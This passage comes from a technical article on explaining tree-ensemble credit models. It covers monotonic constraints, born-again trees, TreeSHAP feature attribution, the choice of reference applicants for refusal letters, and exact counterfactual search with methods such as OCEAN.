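| 60% or less | No | Under €30,000 | +1.3 | +1.15 | 1 |
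| 60% or less | No | €30,000 or more | +1.8 | +1.95 | 0 |

No score moves by more than 0.15, but two of the eight decisions change. Low earners with heavy card use and no missed payment are now refused loans, while low earners with light card use and a missed payment now get them.

Our applicant is still refused, but for different reasons. Lower card use alone would now reverse the decision, and a clean payment record alone would not. Under the three-tree model, the opposite was true. A lender that changes its model therefore has to rewrite its explanations, even for people whose decisions stay the same.

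The last column shows a cruder scorecard that reproduces all eight original decisions. It gives two penalty points for a missed payment and one each for heavy card use and low income, and the lender refuses anyone with three or more. Applicants with scores of +0.1 and +1.0 both get two points, so a lender that sets interest rates by score could not tell them apart. An EBM could avoid both problems with one pair table for missed payments and income, in which each of the four cells would adjust the score up or down by 0.15.

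These versions imitate the old model, but a real lender would fit the new model to repayment records. If the interaction in tree 2 were an accident of the training data, the additive model might predict better.

### Keeping scores moving in the right direction

A boosted model may score someone who earns €41,000 below an otherwise identical person who earns €39,000, only because a few past borrowers in that range defaulted. The developer can prevent this with a monotonic constraint, which specifies that a higher income must never lower the score. During training, the program rejects any split on income that would give higher earners a lower value, and it limits the values of later leaves so that further splits cannot reverse the order. Because a higher income then never lowers the output of any tree, it never lowers their sum.

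The three-tree model already obeys such a rule for each of its features. Constraints do not make a 500-tree model readable, but they guarantee that some simple statements about it are true. For instance, the lender can assure applicants that a higher income would not have counted against them, provided nothing else changed.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how monotonicity constraints affect AUC on five public credit data sets with three boosting programs. AUC is the share of pairs of one defaulter and one repayer in which the model rates the defaulter as riskier. On the largest data set, with 829,347 training loans from the lending platform Lending Club, constraining three of the eight features lowered AUC by at most 0.1%. AUC fell most, by 2.0–2.9%, on a set of 7,352 Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features. The squared error of the predicted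 probabilities also rose by about 13% on that set, which would matter to a bank that sets prices or reserves from those probabilities.

Koklev also deliberately imposed constraints in the wrong direction. With XGBoost, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Developers should therefore constrain only features whose direction of effect is clear. Koklev suggests leaving age unconstrained, because risk may fall and then rise as people get older.

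### Turning a forest into one tree

Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed "born-again" trees in 1996. They used an ensemble to label a large set of artificial cases and trained a single tree on those labels. The result is a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original. If a lender makes decisions with the ensemble but explains them with the surrogate, and the two agree on 95 applicants out of 100, the other five get reasons for a decision that the lender did not make. The lender can avoid this by using the surrogate to make the decisions too, but then it has to accept the surrogate's accuracy.

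*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to build the smallest tree that gives the same decision as a forest for every possible input. The method divides the possible inputs into boxes at the forest's thresholds, then works out the smallest tree for each group of boxes from the smallest trees for its parts. The problem is NP-hard, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of features.

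For the loan model, the exact tree needs three questions. Applicants with no missed payment get the loan. Those with a missed payment and card use over 60% do not. The rest get it if their income is €30,000 or more. This tree has four leaves, while the ensemble has seven. It gives all eight decisions correctly but discards the scores.

Exact trees are usually much bigger than the forests they copy. Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six data sets. The forests had 51 leaves on average, and the shallowest exact trees had 567. On breast cancer records, a forest with 61 leaves became a tree with 2,279. For a model with 500 trees of depth 6, the only general guarantee is that the exact tree needs at most 3,000 questions in a row.

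Much of this growth comes from combinations of features that no one in the training data had. Vidal and colleagues removed splits that had no training cases on one side, which cut the average to 33 leaves and lowered accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree no longer matches the ensemble exactly, so it may give an unusual applicant a different decision. They also offered a faster method that copies the ensemble exactly but produces trees with about 20% more leaves.

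### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations making high-stakes decisions should avoid models that need post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she argued that explaining such models perpetuates bad practice and could do serious harm. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the people who receive it cannot tell whether it is wrong about them. Rudin also reasoned that many models often fit the same data about equally well, so a readable one is probably among them. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never look for one.

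The argument about fidelity applies to explanations that summarise the whole model. An explanation of one applicant's decision, such as "Without the missed payment, we would have granted the loan", can be far simpler than the ensemble and still be exactly true. Some post-hoc methods for trees give exact explanations of this kind, although others are misleading.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares Rudin's criticisms but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. A lender with a table of applicants can still choose a decision tree, so Rudin's advice remains practical in that case.

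A readable model also needs inputs that people can understand. Suppose a scorecard deducts 80 points for a low credit bureau score and 30 for a "spending risk" category bought from a data broker. The applicant can check the arithmetic but learns nothing about why the bureau or the broker rated them badly. An ensemble that used missed payments and income directly might be easier to explain.

People can misread a simple model too, especially when its features are correlated, as card utilisation and total card debt usually are. One model might add 0.5 for high utilisation and subtract 0.7 for high debt, while another ignores utilisation and subtracts 0.2 for high debt. Both models subtract 0.2 from the score of anyone with high utilisation and high debt, so their predictions may be almost identical. But a loan officer reading the first model could conclude that using up a card limit helps an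 applicant. A monotonic constraint that prevented the score from rising with utilisation would have ruled out the first model.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, states that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. Recent results suggest that this is roughly true of EBMs and boosted trees but not of linear models. *TabAbax* (2026), a November report on a new foundation model, includes TabArena benchmark results for 38 data sets where the outcome is a category, such as repaid or defaulted. The new model is not among those compared here, so its developers had little reason to favour any of them.

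| Model, tuned and combined | Elo rating | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,365 | 20.1% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Random forest | 1,185 | 25.0% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% |

The Elo rating comes from chess and predicts how often one model will beat another. A 400-point lead means winning 91% of the time, as Erickson and colleagues explain. LightGBM's 114-point lead over the EBM means it should be more accurate on about two data sets in three. The EBM has a similar lead over the random forest, so an organisation that replaces a forest with an EBM may well gain accuracy.

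EBMs do much worse when they have to predict an amount, such as the cost of a claim. On 13 such data sets, LightGBM leads EBMs by 365 points and should win about 89% of the time. TabArena also averages several fitted versions of each model, so a lender that wants one readable set of tables might do slightly worse than these figures suggest. And the benchmark leaves out data that change over time, as loan records do.

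The Polish credit data from Biecek and colleagues help to show what such differences mean for a lender. To convert the boosted model's lead over logistic regression (a Gini coefficient of 0.67 against about 0.64) into defaults, assume that:

- 100,000 people apply, and 10% of them would default
- the lender approves the 70% with the best scores
- the scores of repayers and defaulters form two bell curves of equal width

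The Gini coefficient then equals 2Φ(d/√2) − 1, where d is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A Gini of 0.67 gives a distance of 1.38, and 0.64 gives 1.29. Of the 70,000 borrowers approved under each model, about 2,420 default with the boosted model and about 2,660 with logistic regression.

The simpler model therefore leads to about 240 more defaults, or one extra default for every 290 loans. If each costs €2,000, the lender loses about €480,000 more. Since the number of approvals is fixed, about 240 people who would have repaid also miss out on a loan, so applicants benefit from a more accurate model too.

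This probably overstates how much worse a readable model would perform. The researchers used XGBoost to help select the features, which may have favoured boosted trees, and they did not report results for an EBM. In the TabArena results, the EBM closes almost four-fifths of the gap in error between the linear model and LightGBM. If it did the same here, the difference would be about 50 defaults.

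A 2018 competition held by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, became a well-known test of Rudin's position. FICO released data on credit applications and asked teams to build a black-box model and explain it, but Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead. Vidal and colleagues later used FICO data on 10,459 applicants and found that a forest and a pruned tree with about 16 leaves were both right 69.7% of the time. Their forest had only ten shallow trees, however, so a well-tuned ensemble might have done better.

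### When each option makes sense

None of the laws described so far requires any of these options by name, so an organisation can decide by comparing the accuracy it would gain with what it would spend on producing and checking explanations. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones and then to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step.

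| Option | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Scorecard or single tree | The model needs few features, people must be able to check results by hand, and tests show little loss of accuracy |
| EBM | The outcome is yes or no, features interact mainly in pairs, and experts want to inspect or correct the model before use |
| Ensemble with monotonic constraints | The organisation has plenty of data and knows which way the main features should count |
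| One tree in place of a forest | The forest is small, it uses few features, and only the decision matters |
| Unconstrained ensemble with post-hoc explanations | The extra accuracy is worth a lot on new cases, and the organisation can check explanations against the model |

A lender with a million past loans and a clear idea of how income and missed payments should affect its decisions has little reason to leave its ensemble unconstrained. A clinic with 2,000 records should probably try an EBM first, because its doctors can check the model for treatment effects like the one in the asthma case. An employer that ranks candidates would get too many ties from a tree with 16 leaves, which can give at most 16 different scores.

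## Computing how much each feature counted

A lender that keeps its ensemble has to work out the reasons for each refusal separately, usually by feature attribution. When features interact, as a missed payment and a low income do in tree 2 of the loan model, the lender needs a rule for dividing their joint effect, and the standard one is the Shapley value.

### An average over every order

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed the rule in 1953 as a way to share a group's profits according to what each member contributed. To apply it to a score, the lender first picks a reference applicant, the person or group with whom it compares the refused applicant. It then replaces the reference applicant's features with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and notes how far the score moves at each step. The steps add up to the gap between the two scores. But when features interact, the size of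 a step depends on which features have already changed. A feature's Shapley value is the average size of its step over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant with the refused applicant's values for the features in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S change before feature i. With three features, a first or last step has a weight of 1/3, and each of the two possible middle steps has a weight of 1/6.

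Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, list four properties that together single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gap.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features with the same effect in every combination get the same value.
- Linearity: the values for a sum of models are the sums of the values for each model.

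Linearity is especially useful for tree ensembles because a program can explain each tree separately and add up the results. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) stress another property, consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, the value assigned to that feature never falls. They show that several older measures for trees are not consistent.

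They also checked the rule against intuition by showing 34 people a small tree in which a fever and a cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asking them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. This gives the rule only modest support, since the tree treated the two symptoms alike and few real models are so simple.

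The four properties determine how to divide a gap, but the lender has to decide which gap to divide.

### One refusal and two reference applicants

The refused applicant has used 80% of the card limit, has missed one payment and earns €28,000, which gives a score of −1.3. Suppose the lender chooses a reference applicant who has used 30% of the limit, has missed no payments and earns €40,000. That person scores 1.8, so the refused applicant's score is 3.1 lower.

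Tree 1 uses only card utilisation and gives −0.8 instead of +0.4, a difference of −1.2. Tree 3 uses only income and gives −0.2 instead of +0.3, a difference of −0.5. Tree 2 uses two features, so there are two orders to average:

| Order of changes | Tree 2 at the start | After the first change | After the second change | Step for missed payment | Step for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then income | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
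| Income, then missed payment | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Average | | | | −1.1 | −0.3 |

Income therefore gets −0.3 from tree 2 and −0.5 from tree 3, or −0.8 in all.

Now suppose the lender chooses a reference applicant nearer the cut-off, who has used 70% of the card limit, has missed no payments and earns €32,000. This person scores 0.6. The figures for missed payments and income stay the same, because both reference applicants fall on the same side of those thresholds. But this one, like the applicant being assessed, has used more than 60% of the limit, so the figure for card utilisation is zero.

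| Feature | Against the first reference applicant | Against the second |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −1.2 | 0 |
| Missed payment | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Income | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total gap | −3.1 | −1.9 |

For the same applicant, model and score, a letter based on the first comparison would give card utilisation as the main reason, but a letter based on the second would not mention it.

### How TreeSHAP shortens the calculation

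With three features, there are eight mixed applicants to score. Each additional feature doubles the number, so M features give 2ᴹ. The Polish credit models that Biecek and colleagues built had 63 features, which give about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ mixed applicants. A computer scoring a billion of them per second would take 292 years to explain one decision.

For many models, programs therefore estimate Shapley values from samples. Exact calculation is generally feasible only when a model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit, according to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026). Trees have such a structure, and the TreeSHAP family of algorithms uses it.

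The shortcut is easiest to see with a single reference applicant. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that each path acts as a list of conditions joined by "and". A mixed applicant therefore reaches a particular leaf only if certain features come from the refused applicant and certain others from the reference applicant. All other features are irrelevant to that leaf, so the sum over sets reduces to a short formula. Suppose a leaf has the value b, and reaching it takes a features from the refused applicant and r from the reference applicant. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) proves a version in which the leaf adds b·(a − 1)!·r!/(a + r)! to each of the a features and subtracts b·a!·(r − 1)!/(a + r)! from each of the r features.

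For tree 2 and either of the two reference applicants, the calculation is:

| Leaf value | What reaching the leaf requires | Missed payment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Both features from the refused applicant | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.3 | Payment record from the refused applicant, income from the reference applicant | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| +0.5 | Payment record from the reference applicant | −0.5 | 0 |
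| Total | | −1.1 | −0.3 |

The totals match the earlier averages, even though the program never listed an order. It visits each leaf once for each reference applicant, so the work depends on the number of trees, leaves and reference applicants, and no longer doubles with each extra feature.

The hardness results of Bassan and colleagues do not rule out this shortcut, because TreeSHAP explains the score, not the final decision. The score is a sum, so the program can take the trees one by one.

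### Two versions that can disagree

The version just described is interventional TreeSHAP. When the lender supplies a group of reference applicants, this version averages the results over the group. Averaging over the two reference applicants above gives card utilisation −0.6, the missed payment −1.1 and income −0.8, so the missed payment now counts most.

The original version, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, is path-dependent and needs no reference applicants. At a split on a feature in S, the calculation follows the refused applicant's branch. At any other split it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Doing this separately for every set would take work proportional to T·L·2ᴹ, for T trees with L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP instead sends all the sets down the tree together and tracks the proportion of sets of each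 size that reaches each point, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on set size. This takes work proportional to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the trees. For 500 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves and 20 features, it reduces the work from about 34 billion units to 1.2 million. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

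The two versions give different results whenever features are correlated, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Filom and colleagues at the American lender Discover found that path-dependent values depend on how a tree's questions are arranged, so two trees that give everyone the same output can rank the features differently.

For example, suppose the lender trained the loan model on 100 people, of whom 40 had missed a payment and 60 had not. Thirty of those who had missed a payment earned less than €30,000, compared with ten of those who had not. Half of the 100 had used more than 60% of their card limit. Tree 2 splits on missed payments first and then on income. A rearranged tree could split on income first and still give every applicant the same output.

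| Method | Missed payment | Card utilisation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, original tree 2 | −0.795 | −0.6 | −0.405 |
| Path-dependent, rearranged tree 2 | −0.445 | −0.6 | −0.755 |
| Interventional, either tree, with all 100 as reference applicants | −0.69 | −0.6 | −0.51 |

Each row adds up to −1.8, the applicant's score minus the average of 0.5. The rearrangement doesn't change anyone's score, but it reverses the path-dependent ranking, moving income from last to first.

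That is a serious weakness in a legal notice, since a refused applicant has no reason to care how the program arranged its splits. Interventional values depend only on the scores, so they are the better choice for the reasons given in a notice. However, computing them mixes two people's features, which can produce a person who could not exist, such as one with a high card balance, a high limit and a utilisation that does not match the two. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) chose the path-dependent version partly for this reason, citing arguments that unrealistic mixtures make explanations unreliable and open to manipulation.

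A lender may not know which version it is using. XGBoost's built-in function computes path-dependent values. The popular SHAP software package offers both versions, and its default was interventional when Filom and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Recent gains in speed and accuracy

Interventional values used to be slow to compute with a large reference group. Filom and colleagues report that the SHAP package's documentation recommended using only 100 to 1,000 people, although a small sample makes the averages less accurate. Nadel and Wettenstein's program, WOODELF, prepares the reference group once instead of once for every person it explains. On a data set with 127 features, it explained three million rows against five million reference rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. Nadel and Wettenstein put the best earlier method, on any hardware, at 44 minutes. A lender can now compare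 each refused applicant with a very large group, so speed is no longer a good reason to prefer the path-dependent version.

That version has improved as well. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the fact that a Shapley value is also an average over a probability p. The program lets each of the other features change with probability p, computes the expected step for the feature in question, and averages that step over all values of p from 0 to 1. In tree 2, with either reference applicant, the expected step for the missed payment is −0.8 − 0.6p, which averages to −1.1 as before. The program needs only eight values of p, even for deep trees. On an ordinary processor, it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the earlier code across 12 XGBoost models. The developers have merged it into XGBoost for the release after version 3.2.0.

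The new method also deals with rounding errors. An algorithm that is exact in theory can give wrong values on a computer, which stores only a limited number of digits. In tests by Wettenstein and colleagues, the older TreeSHAP code became unstable once trees were more than 32 levels deep, though credit models are usually much shallower. Li and colleagues found that Linear TreeShap, a faster variant from 2022, could have errors up to 10¹⁵ times as large as those of their own stable algorithm. A lender can catch many such failures by checking that each applicant's values add up to the gap in scores, though a correct total does not prove that the individual values are right.

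### Choosing the reference applicant

For lenders, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, describe several possible reference points:

- an ideal applicant, with the best or nearly the best value on every feature
- an applicant with a middling value, such as the median, on every feature
- the nearest point at which the lender would approve this particular applicant
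- the nearest such point that the applicant could reach by changing only certain features

The first option, comparison with an ideal applicant, is common practice according to Nair and colleagues. But almost every applicant falls short of the ideal on almost every feature, so the list of reasons is long and does little to explain the refusal. The nearest approvable point is more relevant, but it differs from one applicant to the next, which makes it harder to explain to many customers, and its position depends on an estimated model.

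In their example, Nair and colleagues built a reference applicant from the 75th percentile of each feature. This applicant had a predicted default risk of 1.6%, well below the bank's limit of 25%. A reference applicant assembled feature by feature may also be unlike anyone who ever applied. Comparing the applicant with many real people who were only just approved, and averaging the results, avoids both problems.

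Even then, the lender has to decide which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the two ended up in the same leaves. Switching from one group to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing XGBoost with another boosting program changed it for at most 6% when the reference applicants stayed the same.

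One refused applicant had used 53% of a credit limit and had an account more than 90 days overdue. Each figure below is a feature's contribution to the predicted log-odds of default, so positive figures count against the applicant.

| | 50 random near-passers | 50 similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the credit limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
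| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |

The similar group had also paid late, so late payments explained less of the difference and heavy borrowing more. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. They treat the choice between the groups as a policy decision that mathematics cannot settle.

A lender can still justify its policy. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Explainability* that people need explanations most when a result conflicts with what they expected. Someone who expected approval wants to know what separated them from the people who got it, which favours comparing them with near-passers rather than the whole pool of applicants. Regulation B accepts both comparisons. A random sample of near-passers also seems safer than a group chosen for its similarity to the applicant,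 because choosing a similar group tends to remove from the letter whatever the applicant shares with it.

The same effect lets a lender hide an awkward reason. For example, if our lender compared the applicant only with low earners, income would disappear from the letter. The lender should therefore set the rule for choosing reference applicants before it sees whom the model refuses.

### From figures to stated reasons

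Credit files often contain several measures of the same thing. In the Wells Fargo example, which used simulated data and a neural network with ten features, three measures of overdue debt accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of one applicant's gap, and the age of the credit history accounted for 27%. Three of the top four features therefore described the same problem. Nair and colleagues then grouped correlated features so that they changed together. Overdue debt now accounted for 76% of the gap and the age of the credit history for 30%, with balances offsetting some of the total. The applicant would then get two clear reasons that don't overlap.

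Grouping also prevents impossible mixtures, because a card's balance, limit and utilisation always come from the same person. But the lender has to define the groups before running the calculation. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the value of a group does not generally equal the sum of its features' separate values, so adding up the output of ordinary TreeSHAP may give the wrong figure. In the Wells Fargo case, the three separate values add up to 77%, which happens to be close to the right answer.

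The lender then puts each group into words. A group's value does not identify which feature to name, so the lender has to check the underlying values each time. Revolving credit, for example, could count against someone because of a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The applicant in the table had about twice the average balance of the similar group and much the same limit, so high utilisation would be a fair description.

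It must also check the direction of each feature's effect. The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file contributed an unfavourable +0.40 when compared with the random group, whose oldest accounts averaged less than seven years. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that, among heavy borrowers, a younger file meant less risk. A program that turns every unfavourable figure for file age into "credit history too short" would have told this applicant something false. A monotonic constraint could have prevented this by keeping the model from penalising a longer history.

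A lender can also report effects that belong to a combination of features. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues also introduced, separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. Measured against the first reference applicant, the −3.1 divides into −1.2 for card utilisation, −0.8 for the missed payment, −0.5 for income and −0.6 for the missed payment and low income together. The last figure allows the lender to write "A missed payment counts more heavily against people who earn less than €30,000", which one value per feature would not support. This version suits a European letter because European courts have asked how features weigh against one another.

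The lender can decide how many reasons to state by ranking the feature groups that counted against the applicant and stopping when it has covered most of their total, or at four reasons if that comes first. It should measure each share against the sum of the unfavourable values, not against the gap, because favourable features reduce the gap. In the simulated case, late payments contributed +1.87, more than the whole gap of 1.76. If "most" means at least 80%, our applicant gets three reasons with the first reference applicant and two with the second. A slightly different reference group could reverse near-ties such as −1.2 and −1.1, so where the law requires reasons in order of importance, the lender needs a reference group large enough to keep the order stable.

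Finally, someone who later checks the letter must be able to repeat the calculation. That requires a record of:

- the version of the model and the applicant's data
- the attribution program and the version of TreeSHAP
- the reference applicants and the rule for choosing them
- the feature groups and their values
- the table that turns groups into wording

The lender also has to draw a new reference group whenever it retrains the model. In the simulation, about a fifth of the people who narrowly passed under the XGBoost model failed under a CatBoost model with the same approval rate.

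### How people can misread the figures

An attribution describes how a model used a feature, but people easily mistake the feature for a cause of default. A reader of the pneumonia models could similarly have concluded that asthma protects patients. The −1.1 for a missed payment does not mean that missing the payment makes the applicant less able to repay. Losing a job could cause both the missed payment and the difficulty repaying.

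The figure does not even measure how much the feature reveals about default. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, revolving credit contributed an average of 0.42 to the gaps of refused applicants. But learning a refused applicant's revolving credit after the rest of the file raised the log-odds of default by only 0.19 on average, because late payments and credit enquiries already gave much of the same information.

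An applicant can also get a large figure while being close to an acceptable value. The loan model's output jumps at 60% utilisation, so a person who has used 61% of the limit gets the same −1.2 as one who has used 99%. Nair and colleagues think such jumps are hard to justify to applicants, but expect them to be small in ensembles of many trees.

The list does not show what an applicant should change to get the loan, though it is easy to read it that way. Against the first reference applicant, card utilisation comes first with −1.2, but lowering it would not be enough to get the loan. The missed payment comes second with −1.1, yet without it the applicant would have got the loan, because the score would have been 1.4 higher. The −1.1 is the average of the missed payment's effect for someone with a high income (−0.8) and for someone with a low income (−1.4), and this applicant has a low income.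 The lender has to search the model's scores directly to find out what would reverse the refusal.

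## Computing what would have changed the decision

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have got them the loan, and a counterfactual explanation answers that question. For the three-tree model, a computer can find the answer by scoring all eight kinds of applicant. A model with 500 trees divides applicants into far too many kinds to score them all, so the lender needs a method of searching them.

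### The nearest applicant who would have succeeded

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where the GDPR does not require it. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. A counterfactual can do this without describing how the model works internally. The EU's Court of Justice later accepted that a counterfactual statement may suffice.

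Many different changes could reverse a refusal, so the method looks for the smallest. It searches for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the altered applicant's score and y′ is the score to be reached. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from the real applicant. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

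For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggested

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the feature's median. Dividing each difference by it puts euros and percentage points on a common scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

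The choice of distance has a large effect. The three researchers tested a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an ordinary squared distance, the search mostly changed the earlier grades, and for one student it proposed an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the formula above, it did not change the earlier grades. The model would have predicted average first-year grades for one student if the exam score had been 34 instead of 39.

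The formula fails for missed payments if more than half of all applicants have none, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is then zero. The lender has to set the distance for missed payments itself. Suppose it counts removing the missed payment as a distance of 1, and the deviations are 20 percentage points for card utilisation and €8,000 for income. Lowering utilisation from 80% to 60% and raising income from €28,000 to €30,000 is then a distance of 20/20 + 2,000/8,000 = 1.25, so removing the missed payment is the nearer change.

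### Why trees need a different search

Wachter and colleagues used a gradient method, which calculates how a small change in each feature would move the score and then takes a step in the best direction. This suits neural networks, whose scores change smoothly. A tree ensemble's score stays constant between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one. In the loan model, lowering utilisation from 80% doesn't change the score until utilisation reaches 60%, so a gradient method that starts at 80% has no direction to follow.

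Finding what would have changed the decision is easy for a linear model but can be hard for a large tree ensemble, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Early methods for trees used shortcuts. One replaces each sharp split with a smooth curve, so it searches an approximation of the model. Another, feature tweaking, takes one tree at a time, makes a small change to the input that would lead to a favourable leaf in that tree, and checks whether the ensemble's decision changes.

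Feature tweaking would try three changes to our applicant's data: lower utilisation for tree 1, no missed payment for tree 2 and a higher income for tree 3. Only the second reverses the refusal. It would never try lower utilisation together with a higher income, because no single tree uses both. If the lender ruled out changing the payment record, feature tweaking would find nothing, even though that combination would reverse the refusal.

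Parmentier and Vidal tested such shortcuts on eight data sets. On six of them, feature tweaking proposed changes that were on average between 1.4 and 31.7 times as large as necessary, and on the other two it found no valid change. For a set of credit card customers, the changes were about ten times too large, so someone who followed the advice could change far more than they needed to.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

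Parmentier and Vidal's method, OCEAN, searches for the smallest change that would have altered the decision. It treats this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. A solver divides the possible changes into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better one than the best found so far. When no group remains, the solver has proved that no smaller change would work.

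The program has three sets of unknowns besides the feature values:

- λ for each level of each tree, which is 1 if the altered applicant goes left there and 0 if they go right
- y for each question and leaf, which is 1 if the applicant passes through it
- μ for each threshold of each numerical feature, which is 0 if the applicant's value is at or below the threshold and positive if it is above

The main constraints, adapted here to a lender that compares one score with a cut-off of zero, are:

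| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| y = 1 at the first question of every tree | The applicant enters every tree |
| y(question) = y(left branch) + y(right branch) | The applicant leaves each question by one branch |
| At each level, the y values of all left branches add up to at most λ, and those of all right branches to at most 1 − λ | The path follows the choice of left or right |
| μ ≤ 1 − y(left branch) and μ ≥ ε·y(right branch), where ε is a small positive number | Every tree uses the same value for a feature |
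| F₀ + Σ b·y(leaf) ≥ 0, where b is the number on the leaf | The total reaches the cut-off |

Without the fourth constraint, the solver could treat the same person as a low earner in tree 2 and a high earner in tree 3.

Parmentier and Vidal proved that if every λ is 0 or 1, every y will be too, so the solver has far fewer yes-or-no choices to make. Earlier formulations needed one for each leaf. For 500 trees of depth 6, that would be 32,000 choices, compared with the 3,000 OCEAN needs to choose the paths.

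With 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN took 0.5 to 3 seconds per person on average, depending on the data. Even the hardest test with 500 trees took less than two minutes, while two earlier exact methods were still running after five hours.

The lender can add its own constraints, such as keeping a feature like sex fixed, allowing age only to rise, or requiring one change to accompany another. It can also penalize increases and decreases in a feature differently.

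The program can also require the altered applicant to be realistic. Parmentier and Vidal used an isolation forest, a set of random trees that detects unusual cases. A few random splits are usually enough to separate an unusual person from everyone else, so a short average path indicates an outlier, and the program can set a minimum path length. Without this constraint, none of the 20 answers for the credit card customers was plausible. With it, all of them were, but the measured size of the changes rose from 0.03 to 0.56. The smallest change can therefore be misleadingly small, because it may lead to a combination of features that hardly anyone has, where the ensemble's decisions are arbitrary.

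### Faster exact methods

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a tree ensemble treats two values of a feature the same if they lie between the same thresholds. The program records only which interval each feature falls in, and a constraint-programming solver keeps eliminating intervals that can no longer satisfy all the conditions. In tests on ten data sets with random forests of 100 trees, its median times ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 for OCEAN.

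Much of that advantage comes from faster set-up. After set-up, the two methods took similar times, so a lender that reuses one set-up for many applicants would gain less. Constraint programming also did best on boosted trees. For forests in which each tree casts a single vote, a solver for logical formulas was usually fastest.

A lender can instead do most of the computation before anyone applies. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) use the born-again tree method to convert a forest into an equivalent set of boxes, each with one decision, and then index the boxes. For each refused applicant, their program looks up the nearest box with a favourable decision. On FICO's credit data, it produced 1,000 exact answers in about 18 seconds, while OCEAN took 21 minutes. Feature tweaking found no valid change for 63% of the cases.

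Preparing the index took from under a second to about nine minutes across five data sets. The data sets had at most 23 features and the ensembles had at most 100 trees. Preparation is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The lender would also have to prepare the index again whenever it retrained the ensemble.

Exact methods are also fairer. A heuristic may give one applicant nearly the smallest change that would reverse the decision and another a change several times larger than necessary, and neither can tell which they got.

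### Which change to tell the applicant about

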